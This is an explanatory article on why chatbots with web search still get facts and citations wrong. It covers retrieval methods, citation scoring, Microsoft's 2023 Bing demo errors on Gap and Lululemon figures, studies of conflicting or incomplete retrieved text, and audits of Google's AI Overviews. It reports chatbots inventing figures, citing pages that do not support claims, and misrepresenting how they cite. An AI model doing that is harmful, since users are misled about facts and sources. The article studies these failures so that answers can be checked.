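# Why chatbots with live web search still get facts, figures and citations wrong, and how their answers can be checked

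## How a chatbot answers from live web search

A web-connected chatbot is a language model whose software can search the web and read pages while it answers. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity all offer web search. Their answers usually include links, which can make every sentence look checked, but a chatbot can link to a page without checking that it supports the claim. These systems still cite pages that never existed, cite real pages that don't contain the claim, and combine correct figures into wrong results.

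Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the underlying technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their program searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, divided into 21 million passages, and gave the best few to a language model along with the question. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used the live web instead in *WebGPT*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search Bing, follow links, find phrases, scroll and quote passages in a text-only browser. The model then wrote its answer from the question and the quotes it had collected. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred the best model's answers to answers that people had written using the same browser. Nakano and colleagues also warned that citations made the answers look more authoritative, and that users might rely on them too heavily.

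### One question, step by step

Current products use much the same loop. Google's developer documentation illustrates it with the question of who won Euro 2024, the men's European football championship. This is a good example because a recent model could probably answer it without searching.

The model first decides whether to search. Gemini searches when it determines that a search can improve the answer. According to Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, *Web search tool*, questions about news, prices, scores and other things that change call for a search, while questions about established facts, mathematics and basic science do not. OpenAI also leaves the choice to the model, except in an older interface that always searches. The model may mistake a fact that has changed since its training for a settled one and answer from memory.

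Next the model writes its search queries. For the football question, Gemini wrote one, "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". Anthropic says the typical number is one to three for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. Leaving a qualifier out of a query can bring up the wrong results. Without "UEFA", for example, this query would also fit the European handball championships of the same year.

A search engine then returns ranked results. For Claude, each result includes an address, a title, the date the site was last updated and the content. High-ranking pages can be out of date, unreliable or machine-written. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four chatbots. A detection program flagged as AI-generated about 16% of the pages the chatbots cited.

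How much the model reads of the pages it finds varies a lot, and it may get only excerpts. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, can also open a page and search inside it, and developers can set the amount of search text the model receives to low, medium or high. Since a version dated February 2026, Claude can write a small program that filters the results first, so only the parts it selects as relevant get through. The model may therefore never receive a footnote that limits a figure to one country or one quarter.

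The chatbot then writes its answer. In two sentences, Gemini answers that Spain beat England 2–1 in the final and that the title was Spain's fourth, a record. Mistakes at this stage are often small. According to Nakano and colleagues, WebGPT's false statements were typically slips in paraphrasing or combining information rather than wild inventions.

Finally, the answer cites its sources. The sample response links the sentence about the score to an Al Jazeera article and the sentence about the record to a page from UEFA, European football's governing body. A link can appear beside a sentence that the linked page does not support. OpenAI also gives developers a separate list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of visible citations. Deep research systems, some of them built from several cooperating models, repeat this loop many times before writing a long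 report.

### Model memory and retrieved text

Two bodies of information feed the answer. Model memory is what the model learned in training. Retrieved text is whatever search results, excerpts and pages the software has put before the model for this one answer. Lewis and colleagues called them parametric and non-parametric memory, and one version of their system combined them like this:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

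Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is a possible answer, and $z$ runs over the few passages that the search found. The factor $p(z \mid x)$ is the weight that the search component gives to a passage, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the language model writes $y$ given the question and that passage. Current chatbots generally skip the sum and give the model all the retrieved text at once. In both cases, the passages are only extra input. The trained model still computes the probability of every word, so its training affects each one, even when the passages are good.

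Lewis and colleagues found that their system drew on both retrieved documents and its own memory. When it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, a retrieved document that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the start of the title, but the influence of any particular document then faded. A version of the model without retrieval completed the title when given the words "The Sun". On one set of factual questions, the full system also correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, where a program that could only copy from passages would have scored zero. Some of these correct answers may have come from clues in the passages and some from memory, and a reader could not tell which from the wording.

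The same goes for Spain's record fourth title. Gemini could have read it on the UEFA page, or written it from memory and added the link to UEFA, and the sentence would be identical. A missing link doesn't show that the model wrote from memory, because it may have read a page and not cited it. Asking the chatbot doesn't help much either. Google warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

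### Four ways to make a citation

What looks to the reader like an ordinary link can come about in quite different ways, and the method determines which errors are possible.

The simplest way to add citations is to let the model write each web address itself, like any other text. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested research agents that worked this way, following instructions on citation format and adding the citations as they wrote their reports. This method does not rule out any errors. The model may copy an address correctly from its search results or invent a plausible one, and only a later check can show which it did.

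OpenAI's guide for developers recommends having the model cite sources by short IDs instead of full web addresses. Each source that a search returns gets an ID, such as turn0url1 for an address from the first search. The model writes the ID after the sentence, and software replaces it with the real address. *RAG Citations*, a guide from the model company Cohere, describes document IDs that serve the same purpose. Models can evidently still make up IDs, since OpenAI's suggested instructions forbid it, but a fabricated address can't reach the reader if the software discards any ID that matches no source. The model can still attach a real page to the wrong sentence. It can also cite a page that has since gone offline, because OpenAI's search tool can run on stored copies alone.

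A citation's ID can stand for a whole document or a paragraph-sized block, and the model can add a range of lines. OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems, because exact lines are harder for the model to cite and whole documents don't help the user much. Google's Euro 2024 response links each part of the answer to a web address but doesn't include the supporting passage, so the reader has to find it on the page.

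Anthropic's *Citations* closes part of that gap for documents that a developer supplies. Software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. The model uses a compact notation to point to the sentences behind a claim, and the software copies their exact text from the document and returns it with its location. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid, so the model can't invent a source or a quotation. In Anthropic's own tests, the feature also cited better than a model that was only told to cite. But a genuine quotation may not support the claim, and some claims may have no quotation at all. Because the interface doesn't guarantee a citation for every value, Anthropic advises developers who extract data to check that each value has one. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, adds that developers still have to find potentially relevant documents themselves.

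Claude's web search also returns a passage of up to 150 characters, which can be too short to support the whole answer. Anthropic's own sample uses a question about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The answer gives April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The passage, from Wikipedia, includes Shannon's dates and a list of professions, but breaks off without mentioning Petoskey. The birthplace is correct, but a reader who checks only the passage can confirm only the date.

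The remaining method is to write the answer first and find sources afterwards. An earlier Google help page, *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, describes a button that searched the web after an answer was finished and highlighted in green the statements for which it found similar content. Google cautioned that the linked page was not necessarily one Gemini had used. The current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, no longer mentions the button, but it still describes the links only as content that may relate to parts of the response. A link found by searching leads to a page that existed when the search engine recorded it, but it is not evidence of where the sentence came from. If the statement is false, a search for similar text may well find a page that repeats it.

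*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) compared citing sources while writing with adding citations afterwards, using ChatGPT's answers to 1,000 ambiguous factual questions. When the model was given five retrieved passages and cited them as it wrote, the citations fully supported 73.6% of its statements. When it wrote from memory and software then attached the closest passage to each statement, the citations fully supported only 26.7%. The sentences written from memory were often correct but resembled none of the passages.

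That result comes partly from answering from memory and only partly from adding citations late. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a small separate model added citations to answers that a much larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, had already written for the same benchmark. The citations fully supported 54.8% of statements, compared with 61.4% when the large model cited its own work. However, a larger share of the citations supported their statements (65.9% compared with 58.1%). Adding citations late seems to do modest harm on its own, while the large losses come when the answer wasn't drawn from the passages.

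### Support, citation recall and citation precision

All of these methods produce a link without testing whether the page supports the sentence. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test that anyone can apply. The page supports the sentence if an ordinary reader, relying on that page alone, would agree with it when it begins "according to this source".

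The reader may do some reasoning when checking a claim against its source, so two careful people could reach different verdicts. In one example, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The addition is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim is about the cinema versions, not a longer cut.

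Gao and colleagues used two scores to measure how well citations support claims. Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations, counting only claims that need a source. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Suppose a chatbot makes five claims about the Euro 2024 final and cites three pages. Pages A and B are match reports, and page C is a profile of Spain's coach that mentions neither past titles nor goalscorers.

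| Claim | Pages cited | Citations that support it | Full support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain won Euro 2024 | A, B | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| The score in the final was 2–1 | A | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| The final took place in Berlin | B | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| The title was Spain's fourth, a record | C | 0 of 1 | No |
| Mikel Oyarzabal scored the winning goal | C | 0 of 1 | No |

Three of the five claims have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their claim, so citation precision is 67%.

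Gao and colleagues automated this scoring with a model trained to detect whether one text follows from another. It checks each statement against all its cited passages together, and scores recall as 1 if the statement follows from them and 0 otherwise. A citation scores 0 for precision if the statement lacks full support, or if the cited passage does not support the statement alone and the other cited passages are enough without it. Two pages that each supply half of a claim can therefore both count. The scores matched human annotators' judgments in 85.1% of cases on recall and 77.6% on precision. Agreement was lower on precision partly because the model cannot detect partial support.

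Neither score measures whether a claim is true. All five claims in the table are true, including the two that page C doesn't support. Gao and colleagues found the same difference between correctness and citation quality on a larger scale, using questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations. ChatGPT covered more of the points they had drawn from the reference answers when it wrote from memory than when it wrote from retrieved passages (18.6% against 12.0%), but its citation recall was much lower (15.5% against 51.1%).

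A false claim can also have perfect recall and perfect precision. This would happen if page A misreported the score as 3–1 and the chatbot repeated that with a link to page A. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of their test because they thought it should be measured separately. Nakano and colleagues give a real example of how a bad source can affect an answer. They asked GPT-3 and WebGPT whether people who dream of doing something and make a wish will succeed. GPT-3, which had no web access, had no comment. WebGPT, which sometimes quoted from highly unreliable pages, answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

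## Microsoft's Bing demonstration of 2023: retrieved text mixed with the model's own guesses

In February 2023 Microsoft demonstrated a version of its Bing search engine that searched the web and answered in conversation using OpenAI's technology. The answers were real, but Microsoft had recorded them the day before, according to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report*, so the company had a day to check them.

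Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher who studies search engines, checked the demonstration's answers and published the results about a week later in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), on dkb.blog. He had no complaints about the first three answers, on Mexican painters, Super Bowl parties and whether a love seat would fit in a Honda. The answers on vacuum cleaners, Mexico City bars and company accounts were much worse, mixing facts copied from the web with facts about the wrong thing and details that had no visible source.

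### The Gap and Lululemon figures

Gordon (2023) recounts in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* that Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president who presented Bing, asked it for the "key takeaways" from the latest quarterly report of the clothing company Gap. Bing then compared Gap with a competitor, Lululemon. All the figures it needed were in the two companies' announcements, so it had nothing to calculate. The one complication was that Gap published many figures both as reported and adjusted to leave out unusual items, such as a $53 million write-down on its Yeezy Gap clothing line.

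The table compares Bing's figures with those in the announcements from Gap Inc. (2022) and lululemon (2022). Gross margin is the share of sales left after paying for the goods, and operating margin is the share left after also paying running costs. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Figure | Bing | Company's announcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% | Copied correctly |
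| Gap, gross margin | 37.4%, adjusted | 37.4% reported, 38.7% adjusted | Wrong label |
| Gap, merchandise margin | Down 370 basis points | Down 480 reported, 370 adjusted | Copied correctly (adjusted figure) |
| Gap, operating margin | 5.9%, adjusted | 4.6% reported, 3.9% adjusted | Value not in the source |
| Gap, earnings per share | $0.42, adjusted | $0.77 reported, $0.71 adjusted | Value not in the source |
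| Gap, sales forecast | Low double-digit growth for the year | Mid-single-digit fall in the fourth quarter | Wrong direction |
| Gap, forecast earnings per share | $1.60 to $1.75 for the year | No forecast | Value not in the source |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% | Value not in the source |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% | Value not in the source |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 | Value not in the source |

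The mislabelled gross margin is the hardest of these errors to catch, because anyone who searches Gap's announcement for "37.4" will find it and may well stop there. Bing gave 37.4% as the adjusted margin, but it was the reported one. The error is in the number's binding, meaning whose number it is, what it measures, and its period, unit and scope.

The operating margin of 5.9% is easier to catch because the number isn't in the announcement. Bing also wrongly said the figure left out restructuring costs, when the items Gap had removed were the Yeezy write-down and a gain from selling a British distribution center.

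Bing also wrote that Gap had "reaffirmed" its full-year forecasts, but the announcement contains no full-year forecast for sales, operating margin or earnings per share. Gap did warn that sales could fall in the fourth quarter. Brereton and Gordon both contrasted that warning with the growth in Bing's answer without mentioning that the periods differ. Growth was still the wrong direction for the fourth quarter, the only period for which Gap had given a sales forecast.

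These errors also affected the comparison with Lululemon. With the Gap figures from Bing's summary, Lululemon appears to have earned almost four times as much per share as Gap, but the reported figures give about 2.6 times. The difference between the two operating margins was nearly right, at 14.8 percentage points instead of 14.4, because both margins were too high by similar amounts. Brereton found that Bing's cash and inventory figures were right for Lululemon and wrong for Gap, so a reader who spot-checked the Lululemon column could easily have been reassured.

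People checking Bing also attached real figures to the wrong measure or period. Brereton changed Bing's figure for the adjusted fall in merchandise margin from 370 basis points to 480, but 370 was right and 480 is the reported figure. Gordon said Lululemon's adjusted operating margin was 19.4%, but the company's announcement gives that figure for the same quarter of the previous year.

### The vacuum cleaner and the bars

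Asked about the best-selling pet vacuums, Bing listed three drawbacks of the Bissell Pet Hair Eraser Handheld Vacuum: weak suction, noise and a short, 16-foot cord. It cited an article from HGTV, a home-improvement channel. Brereton found none of these drawbacks in the article and pointed out that the vacuum was cordless.

But Bissell also sold a version with a cord. In *Microsoft's Bing AI, like Google's, also made dumb mistakes during first demo*, Warren reported finding a written review and a video of a model with a 16-foot cord, while the HGTV article linked to the cordless one. Brereton's post now includes a note about the corded version, which may also be noisy. So the cord length, at least, was correct for a different product with the same name. It probably came from a second page that Bing did not cite, or from the model's training data. Either way, the cited HGTV article does not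 support the claim that this vacuum has a short cord.

In its nightlife answer, Bing said that El Almacén, one of the oldest gay bars in Mexico City, had no ratings or reviews yet, although Brereton found 500 on Google. Perhaps the retrieved text contained no reviews, but that would have justified saying only that Bing had found none, not that none existed. Bing also left out that El Almacén was a gay bar, and it called one nightclub popular with young people when the latest review Brereton could find was from 2016.

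### What might have caused the errors

The outputs show which figures were wrong, but not what text the model had received. Microsoft's public statement, quoted by Kelly in *Microsoft’s Bing AI demo called out for several errors*, didn't settle this. The company said it had analyzed Brereton's findings and expected mistakes during the preview.

After the first week of public testing, Microsoft announced in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that it planned to send the model four times as much "grounding data" (retrieved text) for questions such as those about numbers in financial reports. The plan suggests that Microsoft thought the model had been getting too little retrieved text, though the post doesn't mention the demonstration.

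The Gap figures fit that explanation fairly well. Everything Bing copied from Gap's announcement, including the mislabelled 37.4%, comes from near the top. Bing got the operating margin, earnings per share, cash, inventory and forecasts wrong, and these all come further down. We would expect this pattern if the model had received only the beginning and made up the rest. Lululemon's figures don't fit, however. Bing missed the earnings of $2.00 per share, which are in the announcement's headline, but correctly gave the cash and inventory figures, which appear lower down.

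Some of the wrong numbers may have been old ones. In May 2021, Gap Inc. (2021) forecast adjusted earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 per share for that year, the same range Bing gave for 2022. The rest of the forecast doesn't match, since Gap expected an operating margin of about 6% and Bing gave 7%. Lululemon's adjusted earnings for the second quarter of 2021 were $1.65 per share, according to a company announcement on Business Wire. Bing gave the same figure for late 2022, but the margins for the 2021 quarter also differ slightly from Bing's. Coincidence could explain the single Lululemon figure but is unlikely to explain a match on both ends of Gap's range. Even if both numbers were old, it would still be unclear whether Bing found them on an outdated page or produced them from memory.

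Journalists who tested Bing that week found similar errors. Warren asked what was showing at cinemas in London's Leicester Square. Bing cited two cinema chains whose pages had the correct listings, but named two films from 2021. It seems to have relied on the model's memory instead of the retrieved text, although an outdated stored copy of the pages could have caused the same error. Kelly reports that Bing gave Meta's quarterly revenue as $34.12 billion, "according to the press release", and said it had risen. Revenue was $32.17 billion and had fallen.

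### When memory and retrieved text disagree

Experimenters can avoid this guesswork by giving the model a text they already know. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They first asked six models each question without any document, to see what the models answered from memory. Then they supplied a passage containing the answer, intact or altered. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and swapped names for slightly, significantly or comically different ones.

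When GPT-4o's memory was right, it still gave the passage's wrong answer 61% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31% of the time, the lowest rate of the six models. When the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong, the models gave the passage's answer in 79% to 90% of cases and their own in 4% to 7%.

So the models relied heavily on the text, which usually helps when the text is right. Correct passages raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47% to 94% overall, and from 9% to 97% on recent news. Accuracy on drug doses rose less, from 58% to 86%, so GPT-4o still got about one dose in seven wrong even when given the correct figure.

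The models were better at rejecting absurd errors than plausible ones. The reference answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, in treating agitation was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It kept that answer when the passage gave 300 mg, but switched to 45 mg when the passage gave that figure. This is a problem for financial figures, where a wrong quarter or a wrong label often changes a number by only a few percent.

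When a model's memory conflicts with the retrieved text, the model can also give a number found in neither. Asked when the congressman Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a House committee, GPT-4o said 1975 from memory; the correct year was 1976. Given a passage altered to read 1987, it answered 1977. GPT-4o's answers matched neither source in about 6% of the cases where its memory was right and the passage was wrong. For Llama-3, a smaller model, the figure was 26%. Bing's 5.9% may have come about in a similar way, but there is no direct evidence.

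Chatbots normally read several pages, so Wu and colleagues also tried adding four related passages. GPT-4o then followed the altered passage 38% of the time instead of 58%. But when the main passage was correct, the extra text lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 94% to 84%.

They also found that a model was more likely to follow the passage when it had assigned a low probability to its own answer. This suggested a partial remedy in which the model answers with and without the passage, the two confidence scores are put on a common scale, and the answer with the higher score is kept. Among cases where the passage or the model's own answer was right, this method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%. It also raised the rate at which the model ignored a correct passage from 2% to 8.5%.

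These percentages don't estimate how often users get wrong answers, because Wu and colleagues deliberately used many more false passages than a normal search would return, and the models date from 2024. Their questions also needed only one fact each, whereas Bing had to distinguish between two companies and two versions of each figure.

### When the retrieved text is incomplete

Missing text seems at least as likely as conflicting text to have caused the errors in the demonstration. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when the retrieved text doesn't contain enough to answer the question. They call a text sufficient if it allows some plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be true, so a page with a false figure can be sufficient, and a text can be tested for sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer.

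In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Similarly, an excerpt with only Gap's reported gross margin would be insufficient for a question about its adjusted gross margin, and the correct response would be that the excerpt doesn't give the adjusted figure.

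Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the text supplied with a question was sufficient to answer it. The model was right on 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. They then applied it to three sets of about 450 to 500 questions each. In one set, Musique, whose questions each require combining two to four facts, it rated 55% of the texts insufficient, even though the dataset's creators had supplied the passages.

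The stronger models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) did very well when the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models often failed or declined even when the text was sufficient. Better searching would therefore remove only some of the errors.

Making the chatbot decline whenever the retrieved text is insufficient would block many correct answers, because leading models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases. Some of those answers came from memory, but many remained after Joren and colleagues excluded the questions that a model could answer without any text. A passage can supply one missing fact, and the model can fill in the others from memory. Mixing retrieved text with memory can therefore produce correct answers as well as nonsense like Bing's about Gap.

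Joren and colleagues instead trained a small model to decide when the main model should answer, based on the main model's confidence and whether the text was sufficient. The share of the main model's answers that were correct rose by 2% to 10%, depending on the model and the questions.

Their work also bears on Microsoft's plan to send four times as much text. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) modestly increased the share of texts that were sufficient, and raising it further to 10,000 made almost no difference. Extra text helps if it includes the missing line. That is quite likely with a quarterly report, where the adjusted margin is often a few lines below the reported one, but extra text from the wrong page wouldn't help.

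### How much search helps

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of search directly by testing two strong models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking, with and without it. The benchmark has 950 difficult questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each question begins a conversation in which another model asks two follow-up questions, and the chatbot has to cite sources for its factual claims.

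A judge model with web search then looked up the cited sources, reading full texts and PDFs where necessary. It counted a claim as a failure if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support the content. For programming, it judged whole responses, failing those with a nonexistent package or function, for example. The table gives the failure rates.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search |
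|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average failure rate for Claude and cut it by a little over a quarter for GPT. The gains were largest for research papers and medical guidelines, where answers depend on details of particular documents. The rate rose slightly with search for GPT on legal cases and for Claude on programming. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but neither result shows an improvement.

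The 60% in the first column counts true statements with misremembered references as failures, because Fan and colleagues required citations even when a model had no web access. The questions are also hard by design, so the figure is not the share of everything Claude writes from memory that is false. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one agreed answer, they cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search. That is close to the maximum, because about 3% of the benchmark is thought to be faulty.

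For research questions, Fan and colleagues also separated wrong references from unsupported content. Search cut GPT's wrong references from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, and Claude's from 38.6% to 7.0%. Unsupported content fell much less for GPT, from 73.8% to 51.6%, while Claude's dropped from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, the usual failure was citing a real source that didn't support the claim. In one example, a model misdescribed the right source, as Bing had with Gap's gross margin. It correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said its questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

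The judge model also makes mistakes. It agreed with the joint verdict of two human annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, across more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of content, so some of these cases are hard to judge. An error rate of that size could shift the figures by several points, but it could hardly explain Claude's 54-point drop on research questions.

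Part of the difference between the two models may come from the sources they used. GPT cited research papers more often than Claude, which relied more on encyclopedic pages. Fan and colleagues note that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from their search results. A model that cites a paper after seeing only its title and a search excerpt has to fill in the details from somewhere else, as Bing may have had to with Gap's accounts.

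## Google's AI Overviews: how often the cited pages support the summary

### The Stanford audit of 2023

Within weeks of the Bing demonstration, Stanford researchers Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) measured how well Bing and its competitors cited their sources. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, they put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote their own answers. The questions included old Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay topics from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four paid annotators then compared the answers with the cited pages, sentence by sentence.

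On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied (citation precision). The engines differed so much that these averages don't describe any of them well. In the table, overlap measures how closely an answer's wording follows the cited passage, from 0 to 100, and usefulness is the annotators' rating out of 5.

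| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Overlap | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 28.6 | 4.62 |

YouChat often gave no citations, and a sentence without one counts as unsupported. The other three engines average 65% on recall.

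Bing copied most closely and had the highest precision. That makes sense, because the page a sentence is copied from almost always supports it, while an engine that rewords or combines passages can add something none of them contains. But there are only four engines, and the link between copying and precision depends mostly on Bing, since Perplexity copied least and still came second on precision.

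Copying also made some answers useless. One All Souls question asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Bing copied sentences about biological evolution, which were well cited but didn't answer the question. The annotators found Bing the least useful of the four engines and YouChat the most useful, even though YouChat had the worst citations. How helpful an answer seemed was therefore a poor guide to how well it was sourced.

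Recall was 63.4% on old Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia, but only 44.3% on the All Souls questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the engines made unsourced statements when their searches found nothing that answered the question directly. Questions that required combining facts were also a problem. When asked how many Grammys Beyoncé has without Destiny's Child, an engine might find her total and the group's first award, and state both without answering the question.

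### One claim in nine

AI Overviews are the summaries Google places above its ordinary search results. More than 2 billion people see them, including many who never chose to use a chatbot. Google said in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that the summaries "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because they draw on retrieved pages.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested how often the cited pages support the summary. Drawing on that study, Petrova (2026) reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one claim in nine lacked support in the cited sources.

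For 40 days in March and April 2026, their software ran trending searches on Google from a location in Virginia, using a fresh browser each time. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview. For searches phrased as questions, the rate was 64.7%. The software then downloaded the cited pages. A judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into single claims and compared them with the text of all the pages it cited, producing 98,020 verdicts.

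| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*; a cited page says so |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m.; the pages give the start time and the usual length |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film; one page says 2024 and another 2023 |
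| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; a cited page says it loops around without entering orbit |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS; no cited page mentions AXS |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%. These claims were concentrated in some of the overviews, and 41.9% of overviews had none. If the claims had been scattered at random, an overview with the median number of claims, 12, would have had about a one in four chance of containing none. Sixty-four overviews had no supported claims.

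To test the judge model, two annotators reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 of each kind. They agreed with 98, and in the other two, the model had been too generous. The model was less reliable at the earlier step of listing each overview's claims. In 100 overviews, it missed about one fact in six, so those facts went unchecked. In the paper's sample, for example, an overview names ESPN among the broadcasters of the American football draft, but the extracted list leaves ESPN out.

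The larger problem is that the judge model didn't always have the text that Google had. The software skipped social media and video sites, which supplied about 14% of the citations. Of the 9,449 claims rated contradicted or not mentioned, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all of these claims, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That assumption is too favorable to Google, since a video that agrees with a claim doesn't remove the contradiction on another cited page. If the sites supported only the claims rated not mentioned, the rate would be about 6.7%.

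Live information caused a similar problem. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because people were searching for the weather. Google can take temperatures from a data feed, and the numbers on the cited page had changed by the time the software captured it, hours or days later. School closures had the same effect on the jobs and education category. The human annotators couldn't catch either problem because they worked from the same captured text as the model.

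Health had the highest rate of support, at 94.8%, but that figure comes from only 74 overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) audited a much larger sample of 24,060 statements from medical overviews, but its support rate covers only 12,175 of them. The rate excludes statements with no citation, as well as those that the readable pages didn't support when at least one other cited page was unavailable. Because it leaves out uncited statements, the rate doesn't measure how much of an overview a reader can verify.

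Better sources alone probably wouldn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of the sources and the share of supported claims. The sites that overviews cited were already fairly credible, averaging 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for all the ordinary results on the first page. But the top three ordinary results, which people are most likely to click, scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. About 30% of the cited sites weren't on the first page, which doesn't fit well with Google's description of overviews as backed up by "top web results".

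### Unsupported claims and false claims

An unsupported claim can still be true. The Coachella claim in the table may well be correct, and a reader could check it on the ticket seller's site. The Artemis claim is worse, because a page that Google cited gives a different account of the flight. A user who reads only the summary can't tell these cases apart.

The difference matters more when the reader intends to act on the answer. In one example from *Does the Citation Matter?*, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice. The advice may or may not be medically sound, but the parent has no medical source for it, despite the links.

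The AI company Oumi checked separately whether Google's AI Overviews were accurate and whether the linked pages supported them, using 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier. According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), overviews were accurate 85% of the time with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures gives the following breakdown.

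| Model | Correct and supported | Correct, not fully supported | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 | 40% | 51% | 9% |

The newer model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer answers that a reader could confirm by following the links. Someone who treated unsupported answers as wrong would have rejected far more correct answers than wrong ones.

A Google spokesperson told The Deep View that the test had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and asked questions that weren't what people search for. Benchmark errors matter most for the accuracy figures. SimpleQA's small share of faulty questions could shift accuracy by a few points, but could hardly explain why the share of answers not fully supported by the cited pages rose from 37% to 56%. Mistakes by the grading model, Oumi's own HallOumi, could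 affect that figure more. The complaint about the questions is fair. Xu and colleagues' trending searches are closer to ordinary use, though half of them were about sports.

The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) points out that Google may write a new response each time, so the same search can give a correct answer and, seconds later, a wrong one. This makes the results harder to check. The variation should largely average out over thousands of searches, but a screenshot may be the only evidence of a single disputed answer.

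### Why the 2023 and 2026 figures don't measure progress

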